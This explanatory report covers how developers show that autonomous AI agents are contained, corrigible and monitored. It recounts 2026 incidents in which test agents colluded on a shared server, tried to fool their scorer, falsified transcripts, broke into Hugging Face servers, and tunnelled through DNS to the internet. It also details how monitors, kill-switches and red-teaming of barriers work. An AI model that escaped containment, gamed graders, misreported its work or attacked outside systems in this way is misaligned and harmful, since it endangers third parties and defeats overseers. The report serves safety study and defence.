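# Evidence that a highly autonomous AI is corrigible and contained, before it acts in simulated worlds and outside them

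## Simulated worlds, external side effects and what has to be shown

An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, opening web pages, editing files and sending messages. Most agents today are built around a large language model, a program that has learned to write text by training on very large amounts of it. Some of the text the model writes is commands. Ordinary software executes these commands and returns the results to the model, which then writes its next step. A *highly autonomous system* is an agent that works this way for hours or days, choosing its own steps without a person approving each one.

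Before giving a highly autonomous AI a real network and mailbox, developers train and test it in a *simulated world*, an environment with stand-ins for websites, files, services or people, built so that nothing that happens inside has an effect outside. They need some reason to think the AI will not get out before they run it there, and some reason to think it will behave well on real systems and with real people before they give it access to them. Good evidence that the AI will stay contained can be nearly useless for showing that it will behave well outside, and vice versa.

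### How an agent learns inside a simulation

Suppose a developer wants an agent for software research that can take a question from an engineer, such as whether a new way of storing data would make a database faster, and return a report and working code three days later. The developer trains the agent on a cluster of computers with no internet connection. The cluster has the tools a human researcher would want: code repositories, a place to run programs, a browser that opens saved copies of web pages, and a mail program whose "colleagues" are other programs. If the agent does well, the developer will consider giving it the live internet and a real email account.

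The cluster is invented, but it closely resembles a real setup. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI gives its models browsers, computer-use tools and coding environments inside an "offline world" of indexed and cached web material.

The training method is *reinforcement learning* (RL). A model acts, receives a score, and is changed so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In rough outline, the developer of the research agent would start many copies of the model on the same question. Each copy writes out some reasoning, issues a command, reads the output and continues, perhaps for thousands of steps. The reasoning that a model writes out before it acts or answers is its *chain of thought*. When a copy finishes, a grader scores the work. A simple program can check whether the code passes its tests and how fast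 the database runs. For qualities no program can check, such as the report's clarity, developers often use a reward model, a second model trained to estimate how good a piece of work is. An algorithm then adjusts the first model's internal numbers so that the steps of the better-scoring copies become somewhat more likely. The process repeats over many questions.

Training strengthens whatever scored well, whether or not the developer intended it. For example, one copy might make the database look fast by recognising the test queries and returning stored answers. If the grader misses the trick, training makes it more common. This is reward hacking, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes as getting high rewards in training without achieving the intended outcome. Similarly, if a copy gets a good score by going around a restriction,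 training strengthens that behaviour.

Long runs make this worse, because an agent that keeps trying is more likely to get as far as looking for a way around the rules. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the persistence that lets long-running models solve hard problems also gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and that the company's existing tests had missed some of the failures it then saw in internal use.

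### How a simulated task can have real effects

Most mistakes inside the cluster are harmless. If the research agent deletes a customer database, it deletes only a copy, and if it sends an insulting email to a colleague, the email is just saved to a file. An *external side effect* is any change an agent causes outside the simulated world, whether or not anyone intended it, such as a message that reaches a person, an altered file, or an account the agent has entered.

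Whether a side effect is external depends on where the change happens, not on what the agent believes is real. An agent that emails an actual stranger has caused an external side effect, even if it treats everything as a simulation. If an agent tries to rob a simulated bank inside the cluster, believing the bank is real, it has caused no external side effect, but its developer has learned something alarming about it.

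The cached web is meant to keep all effects inside the simulation. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, a news article on Lowyat.NET, reports OpenAI's description of the stored content as something models can use "without risk of affecting external systems". That is true of the stored pages but not necessarily of the whole task, because work done in a simulation can change something outside it in at least three ordinary ways.

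The obvious way out of a simulated world is a live connection. A cluster that is "offline" usually still exchanges some data with other machines, because somebody has to log in, collect measurements and keep records. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI reduced the connections through which its models might reach the internet but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. The software for each of these takes in data from the inside and has some contact with the outside, so a flaw in it can give a model a way out. Developers also have practical reasons to leave connections open. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* notes that switching off network access for the company's coding agent blocks data theft but also stops the agent from downloading the software packages that a normal job requires.

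An AI's work can also have effects outside a simulated world when a person acts on its output. After the research agent finishes its three days, an engineer believes its report and rebuilds a real product around the new storage method. If the report was wrong, customers lose data even though no barrier has failed. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes a deliberate version, in which a model working on its developer's own research could fudge numbers, bury inconvenient results or nudge researchers towards false leads. The article presents this as a possibility, not as something anyone has caught a model doing. An honest error in a benchmark can cause the same harm without any scheming by the model.

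Finally, data or code from the simulation may later be used outside it. OpenAI gives an example in which its coding agent, working within its permitted folder, could alter a local copy of Prettier, a code-formatting tool. The usual command for listing changed files might not show the alteration. The next time the user saves a file, their editor may run the altered tool without the restrictions that applied when the agent changed it. The research agent's working code would pose the same problem once somebody copied it into the company's main repository.

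Data can carry effects too. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* discusses distillation, in which one model learns from another's output, and the danger that the second model gains advanced abilities without the first model's safeguards. OpenAI is worried about outsiders copying its models, but a developer that trains next year's agent on the research agent's transcripts uses the same technique. The new agent will carry whatever it learns from those transcripts wherever it is used.

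Cutting the network cable closes only the live connection. Someone still has to inspect the reports, code and transcripts that leave the cluster, and three days of an agent's work produces a lot of material to check.

### The entry decision and the access decision

The *entry decision* is whether to let a system run in a simulated world, and the *access decision* is whether to let it act on real systems or people. Both are safety decisions, but the entry decision is less obviously one because simulated worlds are meant to be harmless, and for weak models they largely were.

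OpenAI had already partly allowed for the other view by April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy for dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards before deployment for a model at the "High" level and during development for one at the "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to deploy it. Entry became a pressing practical question in July 2026, when OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools.

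Two months later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any RL run on a frontier model. Ideally this documentation would amount to a *safety case*: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. By November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). These safety cases are presumably less rigorous than those in aviation, since in September OpenAI had called that level of rigour an aspiration.

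OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides the path from training to release into three stages. In the research stage, OpenAI trains, tests and uses models in sandboxed environments. In internal deployment, its employees use a model for practical work. In external deployment, people and organisations outside OpenAI get access to it. A model needs a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next.

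The two decisions only roughly match the three stages. The entry decision comes before or during the research stage, each time a new run begins. The access decision first comes at internal deployment, because the model is then acting outside a simulation. At that stage, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's summary of the post, a model may reach the wider internet, the workplace chat program Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. The first access decision for the research agent would come on the day an engineer connected it to a real mailbox, even if it was never released to customers. Release to customers would be a further access decision, with more people affected and less control over what they ask for.

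### Why entry leans on containment and monitoring

OpenAI writes that it depends more heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) is less certain. Part of the reason is that models in development may not yet have completed their safety training, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out. It makes little sense to demand proof of a good disposition before that training is done. RL also keeps changing the model, so a reassuring test result applies only partly to later versions.

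*Containment* means technical barriers that keep a system's actions inside the place assigned to it, whatever it tries. It is suitable for the entry decision because the argument doesn't rely on the model's goodwill. OpenAI describes several nested barriers. The innermost is the *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment in which code written by a model runs with restricted privileges. A virtual machine, which is a simulated computer, surrounds the sandbox and separates the work from the physical computer. Network and cloud perimeters surround the virtual machine and cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Developers look for holes by *red-teaming*, which means deliberately attacking their own system. OpenAI uses its own strongest models as the attackers. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces, it said that such attacks now form part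 of the safety cases used to decide whether training and testing can go ahead.

Any barrier may have a hole nobody has found, so containment also needs monitoring. How well monitoring works depends on *monitorability*, which is how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes in its chain of thought that it is about to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. Like a barrier, monitoring can work even if the model is badly behaved, but only if the misbehaviour is visible and people can stop the run in time.

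### Why access leans on corrigibility and robustness

The developer deliberately opens a gap in the barrier by giving the research agent a mailbox. The agent must be able to send email to be useful, so it can also send the wrong email. The developer might still restrict which addresses the agent can write to. But no network rule can reliably tell a helpful message to a supplier from a ruinous one, since both are text going to a permitted address. OpenAI divides the work the same way in its account of the Codex sandbox, where the sandbox limits what commands can reach and training has to ensure that the model uses that reach as the user intended.

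Some mistakes also become impossible to undo, because the developer can restore the cluster from a backup but can't unsend an email. So it matters a great deal whether people can step in, and whether the agent lets them. *Corrigibility* is the disposition to accept being corrected, limited, retrained or shut down, and not to undermine the people who do it. *Corrigibility in AI systems*, a research proposal from the mid-2010s by Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Patrick LaVictoire of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls it misleading to think that pulling the plug makes this disposition unnecessary, because many programs run across many machines in different places on global networks. An advanced system of that sort may be hard to shut down without its cooperation. Pulling the plug still works fairly well on the sealed cluster, but it may not on the open internet.

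On 29 October 2026, OpenAI released a version of its Model Spec (the public document on how its models should behave) that adds explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). This guidance describes something like corrigibility. OpenAI also warns that its models do not yet fully match the document. The Model Spec is therefore useful as a statement of OpenAI's aims, but it is not evidence for an access decision.

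*Robustness* means that safe behaviour persists in new situations, over long runs and under manipulation. It matters more for access because the real world contains situations that the cluster did not. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that no one can test a model in every environment it might meet, so developers rely on narrower tests and hope that the results carry over. One obstacle is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The research agent might notice that no web page in its world is newer than last spring, or that its colleagues answer every email within two seconds. If it behaves differently because of these clues, its behaviour in the cluster is poor evidence of what it will do with a live connection. OpenAI expects this problem to grow because more capable models are better at spotting synthetic data and staged obstacles.

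### Why one property does not stand in for another

A contained system may still be incorrigible. Suppose the research agent would resist being shut down if it saw a way to, but the cluster gives it none, and it finishes six months of training without one external side effect. A developer who treats that record as a reason to give the agent a mailbox is making a serious mistake, because the barriers produced the record and the mailbox would change them. Conversely, if the agent never tried to get out, a clean record shows very little about the barriers. The same record could come from strong barriers around a hostile agent or weak barriers around a docile one. Only tests that vary either the barriers or the agent while holding the other fixed can tell these cases apart, which is why developers test the barriers with deliberate attackers and separately test how the model responds to correction.

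Reliably decent behaviour doesn't guarantee corrigibility either. Russell and LaVictoire imagine a robot that has learned the goal of relieving human suffering and ignores its operators' latest command to travel to a distant humanitarian crisis instead. MIRI's researchers grant that this is in one sense laudable. The robot might do it every time, under any pressure, and so be robust in a way, but its operators still couldn't correct it, even if they had made a mistake in teaching it what suffering is.

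A corrigible system may also fail under manipulation, because an agent that accepts correction has to know whose correction to accept. The same proposal requires the agent to be convinced that a command really comes from its authorised operator and that nobody is coercing the operator into giving it. On the live internet, the research agent might open a web page with a paragraph disguised as a notice from its developer, telling it to halt its task and forward its passwords to a new address. An agent strongly disposed to defer to its developer may be easier to fool this way, since the attacker only has to imitate the developer. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the October revision treats manipulation by third parties as a separate source of risk from harmful instructions by users or developers and from failures that originate with the model.

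Under the same revision, an agent can faithfully obey the right person and still cause external side effects. The revision makes controlling and communicating side effects a "user-level" principle, so a user can explicitly override it, as thezvi notes with some regret. He relays the view that this changes little in practice, given what users could already do. Still, if an engineer tells the research agent not to worry about side effects and it complies, it has been obedient, even though the people who receive its emails had no say in that instruction.

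## Evidence that the simulated world is closed

*The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) argued that it may be unsafe even to run safety tests on an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with at least human-level intelligence. Depending on its goals, such a system could have reasons to tamper with its test environment, copy itself onto the internet, or talk its developers and operators into doing something dangerous.

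In the paper, a container is a place to run such tests. It should let developers test safely, so that nothing harmful gets out, and reliably, so that the results are true of the system. A system that can change its own score makes a test unreliable even if it never leaves the container. The container also has to be safe and reliable when nobody knows the system's goals or capabilities.

A developer can treat every system as hostile without knowing its goals, but not knowing its abilities is a harder problem, because no container can hold a system of unlimited ability. In practice, a claim that a simulated world is closed means that it is closed to systems up to some level of ability. To support the claim, a developer has to estimate the system's abilities, build barriers, and have attackers with at least those abilities try to get through. If they succeed, the developer repairs the holes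 and has them try again. In July 2026, OpenAI learned that its estimate of a system's abilities had been too low.

### The Hugging Face incident

That month OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, on several of its models. Each task gives an agent software with a known weakness. The agent has to exploit the weakness and retrieve a piece of data, the flag, to prove it got in. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without many of the safeguards its released products have. It relied on the test environment to contain any attack.

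According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each run in that environment had its own isolated workspace, and agents could fetch the software they needed from a package server inside the company instead of from public sites. This was safe only if the server did nothing except hand out packages, agents couldn't find any flaws it had, and agents with separate tasks worked separately. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company had tested and validated the sandbox, which gave it some evidence for relying on this setup.

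The assumptions had already begun to fail in May. During a training run, an agent that couldn't find a file it needed left a note on the package server asking other agents for it. Others found the note and left their own, and by 26 May agents had used the server to reach the internet. A team inside OpenAI noticed some of this around then. In late June, agents gained administrator control of the server. Staff traced an alert to ExploitGym but advised that the run didn't have to stop. The server went down on 4 July, and over the next two days security staff closed the routes they knew about and revoked the agents' credentials. The leaders of that response did not realise how much the agents had been communicating, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that OpenAI had several chances to act before anyone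 outside the company suffered.

Three researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what followed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that on 8 July OpenAI began experiments that launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents. Some of these agents had impossible tasks, because the weakness they were supposed to exploit could not be used to complete them. They looked for ways to cheat, noticed traces of other agents on the package server, and set up a new message board there. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using it. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files.

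The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended weakness. So they set out to fool the scorer. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some risked failing their own task by running experiments to learn something useful to the group. The agents also researched how to falsify their own transcripts. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained falsifications, all small.

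The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. About 700 agents took part, apparently looking mainly for information about how the scorer worked. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of its machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and joined in anyway, while others refused and left. One stopped because of the same worry, then carried on after another agent posted "GO".

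None of this raised the agents' scores. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent got its flag, so the cheat the agents had found in the first few hours would have worked.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI only discovered the connection to its own agents on 20 July, while investigating an alert about activity on its internal systems. By then agents had also taken administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

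### What the two investigations concluded

Both reports trace the attack to agents that were trying to cheat on a test, many of them with tasks they could not solve honestly. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Wijk and colleagues put more weight on cooperation, which let the agents reach milestones that none could have reached alone.

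A developer who tests a barrier against one agent at a time doesn't measure what a group of agents can do together. In July, the barriers had to contain a group that worked for days, divided up the labour and kept notes. The group was a small minority of the agents OpenAI had launched. A barrier that has to hold against tens of thousands of agents can fail even if nearly all of them behave well.

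OpenAI also found that training may have made the leak worse. Unauthorised messages between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident. That model had trained while the first message board and the route to the internet were both open. Because training reinforces whatever scores well, a leak that helps agents with their tasks can do lasting damage even if nothing harmful gets out at the time.

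The reports support different remedies. OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model used the instructions and surrounding software of the released ChatGPT. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents. This view is reasonable, since a hundredfold drop in attempts can prevent as many escapes as a barrier that is a hundred times stronger. But a containment claim should not rely on this drop, because developers sometimes have to run a model without those instructions to learn its full abilities.

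The independent investigation provides good evidence about what the agents did, but no evidence that the repaired environment is closed. The researchers openly describe its limits. They focused on the week from 7 to 13 July and left out the leaks during training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's planned repairs. To read about 1,300 very long transcripts, they relied heavily on AI agents, which they say are often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the researchers say that, except where they note it, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

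Even so, the incident changed what counts as adequate evidence for an entry decision. Before July, OpenAI ran the tests in a sandbox it had validated, with controls that matched its understanding of the threat at the time. In its technical report, OpenAI now recommends that organisations keep attacking their own environments with AI agents, because security checks go out of date. People make mistakes, and several unrelated changes over a few days can open an unintended gap. It also says that each security objective needs several independent controls.

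### How much a second barrier helps

How much a second barrier helps depends on whether the two barriers fail independently, meaning that one's failure makes the other's no more likely. Suppose a system has to get through both barriers to escape, and each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both barriers fail together once in 100 × 100, or 10,000, attempts.

Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a shared cause that disables both at once, such as a flaw in a program that both barriers use. The shared cause then occurs once in 1,000 attempts. Each barrier still fails for its own separate reasons 9 times in 1,000, and both do so on the same attempt 81 times in a million. The total probability of escape is

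0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) = 0.001081,

or about once in 925 attempts. A modest overlap has made escape almost eleven times as likely.

Adding a third barrier of the same quality barely helps if the shared cause disables that one too. Three fully independent barriers would fail together once in a million attempts. With the shared cause, the third barrier only reduces joint failures from once in 925 attempts to about once in 999. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, so the developer would do better to find and remove it than to build a fourth barrier.

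These numbers are invented, but OpenAI had a shared cause of this kind in July. One barrier was supposed to keep the agents apart from each other, and another to keep them off the internet. The two were nominally separate, but both depended on the package server, which the agents used to get around them.

The calculation also underestimates the risk of escape, because it treats each attempt as unrelated to the others. If 1,200 agents each made one such attempt, the developer should expect about 1.3 escapes at the rate of one in 925, and about 0.12 if the barriers were independent. But the agents in July told each other what they had found. Once one agent has found a way through and posted it, the next agent's chance of success is far higher than one in 925. Keeping agents from communicating therefore helps prevent both conspiracies and the spread of an escape method that one agent finds by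 luck.

OpenAI's first repairs fit this reasoning. It removed the package server from the research environment. In August, OpenAI announced that it had removed other shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced the standing privileges in its systems. It had also designed new network controls so that breaking into one workload or supporting service would not by itself give access to the internet. But a design rule isn't evidence that the barriers fail independently. On 20 September, about a month after the announcement, a model in training reached the internet through a configuration mistake. OpenAI paused its frontier training again and used its strongest models to test its own barriers.

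### OpenAI's attack on its own barriers

OpenAI now bases its containment claim on a much higher estimate of its models' abilities. In August, OpenAI said that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks. Given only a general goal, a model at that level can devise new strategies for attacking well-defended targets and carry them out from start to finish. Anyone building a container for such a model has to assume that it can find flaws no human has found, combine them, and attack the security controls themselves.

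OpenAI guards against this with the nested barriers and the stored web already described. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*, a Spanish-language news report, also describes identity controls, traffic filters, and systems that stop a run when they detect dangerous activity. The connections OpenAI had kept for metrics, logging and authentication were an obvious place to attack.

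OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack isolated copies of its infrastructure, and gave them source code and configuration details. Their goals included reaching an outside server, crossing internal security boundaries, and exchanging information with agents that were supposed to be isolated from them. 凤凰网's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the scale of the testing at hundreds of billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. At a typical three-quarters of a word per token, that is more text than a million novels contain.

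Barriers often failed. Agents escaped the virtual machines and found ways to pass messages between isolated machines that shared hardware, although 凤凰网 notes that most of these channels were slow and hard to use. The services that still connected the machines to the outside were especially vulnerable. OpenAI, quoted in Business Standard, wrote that the agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services", and that each vulnerability gave them limited internet access.

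In most of the tests of communication between machines, researchers told the agents what kind of channel to look for or gave them a method of encoding messages. In another, the agents started with only a broad list of weaknesses. 凤凰网 therefore warns against concluding that the agents spontaneously decided to conspire. That is right, but it matters little for containment, where the main question is what a system could do if it tried. The hints do make a barrier's failure somewhat less alarming, because a model in training would have to manage without them, and they also make a barrier's success more impressive.

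OpenAI's overall verdict, in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, is that the agents found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This doesn't rule out routes that were difficult to use, or easy ones that would have set off an alarm. The claim that the environment is closed therefore depends partly on the monitors working and on somebody stopping the run in time. If the monitors share a weakness with the barriers, the calculation about shared causes applies to them as well.

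OpenAI then patched software, tightened network restrictions and reported the flaws the agents had found to the suppliers of the affected products. One flaw, in the data-compression tool Brotli, also affected several widely used programs for running web services. Engadget reports that OpenAI responded to the messages between isolated machines by adding checks to its monitoring systems that look for models trying to collaborate. These checks make the problem easier to notice but don't necessarily close the channel.

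A repair needs to be tested with a new attack, because closing the known routes can leave others open. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about on 5 and 6 July and restarted the tests on 7 July, and on 8 July agents found new routes through the same server. OpenAI restarted its frontier training on 1 October, less than two weeks after pausing it. It has since reserved computing power for continuous red-teaming, and its November account describes teams of its strongest models still trying to break out. This is the right kind of retest, and its most useful result would be the number of new holes found in each round for the same amount of effort. If that number falls towards zero, there are probably few holes left that attackers of that strength can find, but if it stays the same, there are probably many more.

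OpenAI now has far better evidence about its barriers than it had in July, when their first serious test was a real attack. But that evidence also shows that barriers built by a leading AI company after a public disaster still had holes almost everywhere its models tested them.

### Attacks that nobody has tried

OpenAI can only attack its barriers with models it already has, and a training run is meant to produce a better one. During a successful run, the model being trained may become a stronger attacker than anything that has tested the barriers. Giving the red team source code, hints and an enormous amount of computing power partly makes up for this, since a model in training should have less computing power and no source code or hints. But nobody knows how large a gap in ability these advantages can cover. A developer could estimate it by giving an older model all the advantages and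 a newer model none, then checking whether the older one finds every hole that the newer one does. Even if it does, applying that result to the next model would be an extrapolation.

The use of copies is another weak point. Attacking a copy of the infrastructure is much safer than attacking the original, but the original may contain a recent mistake that the copy lacks. Failed attacks on the copy are therefore evidence that the original is secure only to the extent that the two match.

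Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have repeated the containment tests either. The closest thing is a pilot review from 21 July to 11 August, for which METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers have not verified the fixes. The public got a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received, and OpenAI had the right to redact that summary. The review covered the monitoring system as it was before most of the changes that followed the Hugging Face incident.

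An earlier collaboration suggests how outside attackers could help. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team found two new vulnerabilities but at first thought they were useless because other protections blocked them. When the team combined them with a different type of attack, it succeeded about half the time. An internal reviewer who scored each flaw separately might have dismissed both. However, this test was of a released product, and a training environment is much harder to share with outsiders because it contains some of a company's most valuable secrets.

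Finally, there is very little evidence about whether an agent could escape by persuading people. *The AGI Containment Problem* listed persuading developers and operators among the dangers in 2016, but the red team's stated goals are to reach the internet, cross a security boundary, or contact another agent, none of which requires talking an engineer into opening a connection. In July, one agent on the message board did propose sending a polite email to the owner of a dataset to ask for access, and asked the others to consent or veto. Another agent told it not to. This is encouraging, but it is only one conversation, and it doesn't show that any barrier would have stopped the email.

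Reused outputs have had almost as little testing, although the July incident gave two examples of how they could matter. In one, an agent got a tampered file stored under a trusted name, where other jobs at OpenAI could have picked it up and run it. OpenAI found no evidence that any did. In the other, material that agents had left in shared storage remained there after their run ended, and later agents running on a different model found it and used it to regain administrator control.

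A red team could also test this route by telling an agent to hide a flaw in otherwise useful code, sending the code through the company's normal review, and counting how often reviewers miss the flaw. The same method would work for misleading research reports. Until developers publish such results, their evidence that a simulated world is closed covers its network connections much better than it covers the work that staff take out of it every day.

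## Evidence that misbehaviour would be noticed and stopped

The Hugging Face incident convinced OpenAI that sandboxing alone can't restrain highly capable models, according to IT之家's summary of the company's November policy post. OpenAI now claims that the system probably can't get out, and that if it does, somebody will notice and stop it before it does serious harm.

In July, OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running on the hacking tests from which agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on frontier training runs and internal use, which it considered the riskiest work. By late October, it was monitoring every RL run, every evaluation and every tool-using environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, along with all internal use of its coding agent, Codex.

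### The incident of 20 September 2026

A real incident on a Sunday in September tested both parts of the claim, that misbehaviour would be noticed and that it would be stopped. A model in training had to identify the author of a blog post from biographical clues, using only a stored copy of the web, and its search tool kept returning unrelated results. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of what happened next. After trying other search engines without success, the agent guessed that the question came from BrowseComp, a public test of the ability to find obscure information, and searched a stored copy of the test's data for the answer. When that failed too, it began to probe the network.

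A filter blocked the agent's direct attempt to contact a public chatbot. But the cluster's DNS server, which looks up the numerical addresses behind website names, could still reach the public internet, and the agent used it to pass questions to an outside chatbot. After some failures, it received the answer "The capital of France is Paris" to a test question. It then sent 18 more questions, of which 14 contained clues from the task and 4 asked for ways to reach more of the web.

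OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did get through, and the monitors detected it. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, they raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent reached the outside service, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which left staff confused about whether it was supposed to stop at all. They halted it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer had acknowledged the alert.

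OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It also abandoned training that model, even though the reward signal had correctly penalised the behaviour. Penalising a behaviour in training evidently doesn't guarantee that a model won't repeat it, so a developer needs monitors even for misbehaviour that its graders already detect.

### From a detector to a halt

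OpenAI's monitoring system runs checks that take little compute on everything, and runs more compute-intensive checks on whatever looks suspicious. As a language model writes each token, it computes a huge number of intermediate values, called activations. An *activation probe* is a small program trained to recognise patterns in these values that tend to accompany bad behaviour. OpenAI runs probes on every token and sets them to flag too much rather than too little. If the research agent found a forgotten connection and sent a request through it, the probes would check every token it wrote to do so.

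If a probe flags the request, a second model reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use, with the same context the agent had when it acted. If that model also finds the activity suspicious, an investigating agent reads the whole history and can run code in a sandbox to work out what happened. On sensitive workloads, another automated check compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person, because a transcript alone can be misleading. Mediafax reports that in some earlier cases, OpenAI's system had judged that an agent hadn't got out because the agent failed to get the information it was looking for, even though its requests had reached outside services.

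The most serious alerts go to the security and training teams, usually within 15 minutes. In August, OpenAI expected its teams to pause the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. In late October, it was still working on a safeguard to make this pause automatic.

In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service for stopping research jobs. As Raj describes it, each job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. After a stop command, the software stops producing output for the job within 35 seconds. The delay occurs because permissions are stored briefly to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI built the stop into this software because its researchers' own code is scattered and changes too often for a critical safeguard.

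If Control Room breaks down, jobs get no model output until it recovers. The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* says that this rule already covered frontier research and would soon cover the rest. It also reports that the monitoring model can order a stop by itself, which would help when no person is available.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only once a person or program has decided to stop the job. It adds that the underlying research process may keep running without the model. A script that the agent had already started could presumably go on copying files. OpenAI has published no independent tests of Control Room, and no figures on how often it has stopped jobs or how many of those stops were mistakes.

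All this monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the agents being monitored. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total computing it monitors, so the overall amount of computing used for monitoring is unknown.

### How often the monitors are right

A monitor's *recall* is the share of real misbehaviour that it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless activity that it flags. Neither measure is enough on its own, because a monitor can reach a recall of 100 per cent by flagging everything, or a false-alarm rate of zero by flagging nothing.

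Suppose a developer runs 10,000 jobs a week and an agent misbehaves in 10 of them. A monitor with a recall of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent catches nine of the 10, but also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless jobs. Staff get about 109 alerts, of which only 8 per cent are real. If each alert takes half an hour to check, they spend more than 54 hours a week finding nine cases.

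The developer could raise the monitor's threshold for flagging. If the false-alarm rate falls to 0.1 per cent, there are about 10 false alarms a week. But if recall also falls to 50 per cent, five cases of misbehaviour go unnoticed. The developer would need to report both recall and the false-alarm rate to show the workload created by the first monitor and the five cases missed by the second.

OpenAI has published neither rate, though it tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. It reports that monitors built on its GPT-5.6 Sol model caught significantly more cases than those built on two other models, Terra and Luna, partly because it had tuned the monitoring instructions for Sol. Without numbers, an outsider can't tell whether the best monitor catches 60 per cent of cases or 99 per cent.

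Because of false alarms, OpenAI does not page staff at all hours for every workload. Only alerts from frontier training can page someone at night. Other alerts page staff during working hours, and OpenAI has switched paging off for internal Codex traffic.

Using several layers reduces false alarms, but each layer can also miss real cases. If the probes, the reviewer and the investigator each pass on 95 per cent of the real cases that reach them, together they pass on only 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 per cent. OpenAI partly guards against this by sending the reviewer a random 5 per cent of the traffic that the probes did not flag. This catches few of the missed cases, but it helps measure how many the probes miss. If the reviewer finds two real cases in the sample, all the unflagged traffic probably contains about 40. The estimate leaves out any cases the reviewer doesn't recognise.

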